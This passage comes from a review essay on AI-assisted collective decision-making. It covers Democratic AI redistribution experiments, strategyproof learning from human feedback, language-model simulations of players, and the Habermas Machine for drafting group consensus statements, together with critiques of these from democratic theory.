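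A designer who cared only about total earnings would choose the AI, and one who cared about approval would choose the simple rule. The players may well have been right to accept slightly lower earnings for a more equal split. But their ratings mix their opinion of a rule with the effect of having it explained. Players under the simple rule received a clear written account of how it worked, while players under the AI learned only that the manager aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible, a description Koster and colleagues kept vague on purpose. Each player also rated only the manager they had just played under, on five-point scales, so nobody compared the two directly or voted between them.

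It would help to repeat the experiment with equally detailed descriptions of both managers, or with none. Even then, it wouldn't compare an AI trained for welfare with one trained for approval, since the researchers had also selected the simple rule because of its earnings.

Both goals have drawbacks. Total earnings don't show who gets the money, and the designer, not the players, chooses that goal. Approval depends on what people have seen, so someone who has played under only one manager can't know what they would have earned under another, and might favour a rule that costs them money without realising it. Trying both rules before voting, as players did with HCRM, reduces this problem. But the group's total contributions didn't predict votes there either, so the rule that wins votes isn't necessarily the one that makes the group richest.

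More experience might change people's ratings. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row, and earnings rose from the first to the third under the retrained AI but fell under proportional sharing. The published results don't show whether approval also rose. The simple rule also fits the team's view that AI should inform policymakers rather than replace them, because the AI supplied the idea and people could then understand and judge the result.

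### Strategic players, new rules and unfinished policies

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people might learn to exploit a finished rule, or might misbehave during training to influence the final rule. The experiments hardly tested this. Players' choices trained rules that other people would later play under, so the players had nothing to gain from distorting the data. Citizens who expected to live under the final rule could benefit from doing so.

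In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs, a common way to train chatbots. They proved that, with one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including the rater, really cares about.

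A method can make honesty every rater's best strategy, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any such method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, or a quarter with four raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that if honesty is always the best strategy, the voting rule either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Players had no reason to lie in Democratic AI's final vote, because it was between two fixed options. Its training is more vulnerable to lying, because the data help to select one rule from an enormous range.

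As a partial remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine people's estimated preferences by taking the median. If three people's values are 2, 3 and 4, and the third person claims 100 instead of 4, the average rises from 3 to 35 but the median stays at 3. Under extra assumptions, their method leaves raters only a small incentive to lie, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and answers grow. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for Democratic AI, where people could also mislead the system through their contributions.

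Imitation may also fail when the rules change. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. A model trained on data from the years before the jump would have missed it. The common-pool study is somewhat reassuring because its virtual players correctly predicted the success of the simple rule, which wasn't in their training data. But that data included many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional sharing, and the new rule only varied the mixture from round to round.

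Researchers have since tested harder cases with language models as the virtual players. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 250 public goods games with 40 designs that were not in their training data. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as another sample of people would come. A language model scored −1.0 with no information about the players, and 65.5 when it was also given a description of how sharply each player tended to cut contributions after others behaved badly. Supplying every available feature from a list of 30 brought no clear further gain. When the researchers used descriptions from one type of game to simulate another, the results were uneven and sometimes worse than with no description.

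Fitting a model to more human behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will work in a new situation. In *General Social Agents* (2025), AI agents fitted to human data without a theory of behaviour had an average error of 0.264 in new games, compared with 0.259 for unfitted agents. Models built to predict behaviour may do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes one that matched the spread of people's answers in 15 unfamiliar studies more closely than leading general-purpose models did. The general-purpose models made simulated people too alike, which would be a serious flaw in a system meant to predict how a divided group will vote.

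If simulations can't be trusted far from existing data, designers have to try their rules on people before the rules are any good. HCMD-zero's first volunteers played under a referee that shared out money at random, which is harmless in a game played for small sums but would not be with taxes or welfare payments. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is viable only where it is safe to gather data under unfinished policies. They suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance, or starting with a rule already trained in simulation. Tacchetti and colleagues propose starting with the best rule for perfectly rational players. Each of these precautions brings back some of the assumptions HCMD-zero was designed to avoid, since someone has to decide what counts as harmful or how people will probably behave.

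## Is winning votes enough, and can AI-assisted discussion supply what votes leave out?

An AI trained to win votes could learn to please most people at the expense of the rest. Koster and colleagues raise this "tyranny of the majority" objection but reply that it is less pressing in their game, because the poorer players outnumber the richer one, as in real societies. The outvoted minority is therefore the player who started with the most. This reply holds only if taking from the rich is more acceptable than taking from the poor. Many people would agree that it is, but nothing in the AI's score would stop it from favoring three rich players at the expense of one poor one, and none of the experiments included such a game.

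The head player could also defend themselves by ceasing to contribute, as real head players did in Experiment 3. A poor player would lack this defence, because someone who holds 2 of the group's 32 coins can't do much damage by keeping them.

The training score gives minorities some protection, because it counts votes rather than elections won. But once a player is almost certain to vote against the AI's rule, treating that player even worse barely lowers the AI's score. For example, a player with an endowment of 4 might receive 8 fewer coins over the whole game under the AI's rule than under its rival. By the team's voting formula, this player has about a 6 per cent chance of voting for the AI's rule. Doubling the gap to 16 coins cuts the chance to under half a per cent, which lowers the AI's score by only about a twentieth of a vote.

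Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections to the training target, much as laws protect minorities, but they didn't test any. A designer could, for example, subtract points whenever the worst-off player's payout fell below some level. That would discourage the AI from policies that cause severe losses, but someone would have to choose the level and the size of the penalty. In DeepMind's post about the study, Koster and colleagues accept that balancing majorities against minorities needs more work.

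### Who votes, and on what?

Koster and colleagues rely on votes partly because AI researchers may not represent the wider population, but the paid online workers who voted may not represent it either. The team recorded no personal information, which protected players' privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether votes differed by age, income or politics. Chance also decided who was rich in the game, so the votes don't show how people would treat wealth they felt they had earned.

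Tacchetti and colleagues concede that researchers have to decide whom to sample and how to combine their preferences. They suggest choosing stakeholders carefully, developing better voting rules, and using machine learning to help select representatives by lot. These suggestions could fix the sample, but researchers would still decide what people vote on. HCMD-zero removed the need to choose a rival rule, but its designers still chose the game. In both studies, players could vote only on how to share the fund, not on whether to equalise the endowments that caused the inequality.

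Some critics fear "algocracy", in which machines rather than citizens' votes decide society's rules. The team proposes leaving the decision to elected representatives, which meets this objection as long as the representatives can understand what they are adopting. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that transparency helps make policies legitimate, and that large neural networks are often hard to interpret. HCRM is easier to describe because it has no memory, but the AI in the common-pool study had one.

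The philosophers and social scientists Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, are not satisfied by an election at the end. They describe Democratic AI as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and they object to calling it democratic. They set it against several theories of democracy:

- Joseph Schumpeter held that voters choose leaders, who then govern.
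- Robert Dahl emphasised the many organisations through which groups press their interests.
- Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative theorists want the better argument to prevail, and expect people to change their minds as they listen.
- Chantal Mouffe argues that politics involves conflicts of power and identity that nobody can, or should, fully reconcile.

Sætra and colleagues also warn that companies with the data, computing power and expertise to run such systems could gain so much power that "oligarchic" would be a better word than "democratic". Leaving the final decision to politicians doesn't fully address this concern, because the companies could still decide which problems the AI works on and which proposals the politicians see.

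Renaming Democratic AI would settle part of the dispute, but the point about deliberation is harder to dismiss. The method treats preferences as something to measure and satisfy. Players formed their preferences by trying both rules, but they had no chance to give each other reasons. Tacchetti and colleagues, Balaguer among them, concede that training AI on votes captures "only a limited version of democracy", which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language models will help people find agreement through discussion, which would address the lack of deliberation but not the lack of institutions or leaders.

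### Drafting statements that a group can accept

Balaguer had already worked on such a system. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained to write statements that people with different opinions would endorse. Balaguer helped build the software that collected the data, while others designed the experiments and the training.

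Four or five people in Britain each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafts 16 statements based on these opinions. A second model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each draft. The system combines the predictions for each draft into a group score and shows people the highest-scoring draft.

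The group score comes from welfare economics. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement and *n* is the number of people, the score is

*W* = [(1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The setting α determines how much the score penalises unequal agreement. At α = 0, the score is the average agreement. As α grows, it approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. (At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean replaces it.) Suppose three people's predicted agreement is 6, 6 and 1 for one draft, and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The first draft has the higher average, 4.33 to 4, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 1.

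To train the two models, the researchers had 1,524 people rate drafts on seven-point scales for quality and for agreement. The drafting model learned from drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the model would keep producing varied positions for the reward model to choose from. The reward model learned from pairs of drafts to predict which one each person would agree with more. The researchers ran this cycle of rating and training twice.

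In the tests, groups preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without the extra training more than 70 per cent of the time. People also preferred the best of the system's three statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the system, because the members had written to express their own views, not to find agreement. About half the questions divided the group, and in 40.8 per cent of those rounds the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

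Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the system was just writing bland statements that anyone would accept. They secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the input for some drafts. The excluded members agreed with these drafts 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The system was therefore using the opinions it received, although the difference is modest.

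Changing α to choose statements by the average, the lowest score or the geometric mean made no reliable difference to people's ratings, even those of the least satisfied member. This seemingly direct remedy for the tyranny of the majority therefore showed no clear benefit. Bakker and colleagues think the average-based statements already took minority views into account. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the choice between them to matter.

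A randomly chosen example, about speed limits, shows what can happen to a minority view. Two people were mostly content with the current limits, and the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The system's statement describes the current limits as appropriate and proposes stricter enforcement in places such as the roads near schools. It also proposes educating drivers about fuel efficiency and pollution, which nobody had asked for. It includes some of the third person's reasons, but not as support for lower limits.

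### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues developed this approach into the Habermas Machine. The reward model now predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, and the system combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Each person counts equally, and the system doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel. It repeats the process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. They then criticise the winner in private, and the system writes revised statements for another vote. The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults in total.

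To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. Members chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators weren't professionals. The experiment also had no round of criticism and revision, so it compares skill at drafting, which is only part of mediation.

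Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. The published summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages. The judges did think the AI's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

Discussion with the AI also brought people's positions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

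Agreement did not rise among 372 people who rated one another's opinions without mediation, so seeing other views is not enough to explain the change. However, these people only read and rated written opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI works better than a conversation. When a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, the group's views converged by a similar amount. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method of private mediation may matter more than whether an AI carries it out.

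They also measured how much weight minority opinions had in the statements, using software that placed each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. This is good evidence that criticism from the minority changed the statements' positions, but it doesn't show whether the statements kept the minority's arguments. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the smaller side in 20 to 26 per cent.

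Finally, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These people discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions online. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before, which eases some of the doubts about relying on online workers. On five of the nine questions, opinion also shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

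A slanted AI mediator could produce the same kind of shift. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how far its members moved that way (*P* = 0.152), which makes an obvious slant less likely. But the AI could still have influenced people more subtly, such as by choosing more persuasive arguments for one side, and the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the AI.

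### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think that training a system to maximise endorsement rests on a misunderstanding of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never proposed organising discussion around reaching consensus. In Volpe's reading, people need some consensus before they can have a proper discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The system can write such statements, but its training rewards them only if people like them. If a group prefers a statement that plays down a real conflict, as the speed-limit example arguably does, the system will learn to write that instead.

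The same paper describes a criticism by Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), who argue that technological fixes take the politics out of public questions and bypass the organisations that mediate between citizens and governments. Better statements would not answer this objection, which is close to the one Sætra and colleagues drew from Dahl.

Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) assesses the system against a framework for judging how democratic a decision process is. It says the system's rounds of criticism encourage people to go beyond their first opinions, but calls the deliberation "very controlled". *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life instead of automating its core processes.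 Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation loses body language and the chance to get to know other people. But it also reduces social pressure and stops confident speakers from dominating. Which matters more depends on whether an assembly exists mainly to produce a recommendation or also to build trust among its members.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues say it should be only one part of a larger process, with carefully chosen participants and safeguards such as expert testimony. That is sensible, but their own assembly left out expert testimony and fact-finding. A later essay led by Tessler, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), also leaves some parts of deliberation to human moderators, other AI systems or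 the wider design of the event.

The essay centres on a problem posed by the political scientist James Fishkin, that it is hard to achieve mass participation, thoughtful discussion and political equality together. AI mediation might ease this conflict by handling many more opinions than a human mediator could. So far the evidence comes from groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues estimate that a newer language model could process a thousand opinions at once, but they haven't shown that a thousand people would accept the resulting statement.

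### Sending an AI representative

*Habermolt* (2026) points to another limit on scale. Mediators save work for organisers, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Jarrett and colleagues, including Balaguer, had already studied whether a language model could stand in for a particular person, but their aim was to simulate discussions so that designers could improve a decision process before trying it on people. Virtual players served a similar purpose in HCRM.

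Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative by the outcome it produces. They measure how much each person's expected benefit from the outcome changes when models speak for people instead of people speaking for themselves. Two differently worded criticisms are equivalent if they lead the mediator to statements that the person would like equally well. A model that copies most of a person's words correctly can still represent them badly, because a small error early in a discussion can grow in later rounds.

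They tested the idea on 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project, in which 2,290 people had taken part. People wrote their own opinions, and the models supplied only the criticisms of the mediator's first draft. One person had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. A trained model with one billion parameters wrote on this person's behalf that the draft captured the issue well. A model thirty times larger wrote a response that supported the draft but added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people left. When trained models wrote the criticisms in place of people, the predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas untrained models lowered it significantly.

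Jarrett and colleagues based these results on a model's predictions of approval and didn't ask the people concerned whether they felt well represented. Also, when they replaced only one member's criticism, the final statement changed little even if the replacement was poor, probably because criticisms that differed greatly from the rest tended to have little effect on the mediator's output. A poor representative can therefore score well if the person's own criticism would have made little difference anyway. For the same reason, a lone member with an unusual objection may not benefit from the extra weight that revised statements give minorities.

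Jarrett and colleagues say that their representatives are for simulation and shouldn't replace human accountability in real decisions. Someone who sends a representative saves time, but also misses the chance to hear the other members' reasons and reconsider. In a seminar described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, the researcher Manon Revel argues that preferences depend on the setting in which people form them, and warns against systems that allow binding decisions without reflection. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of discussions.
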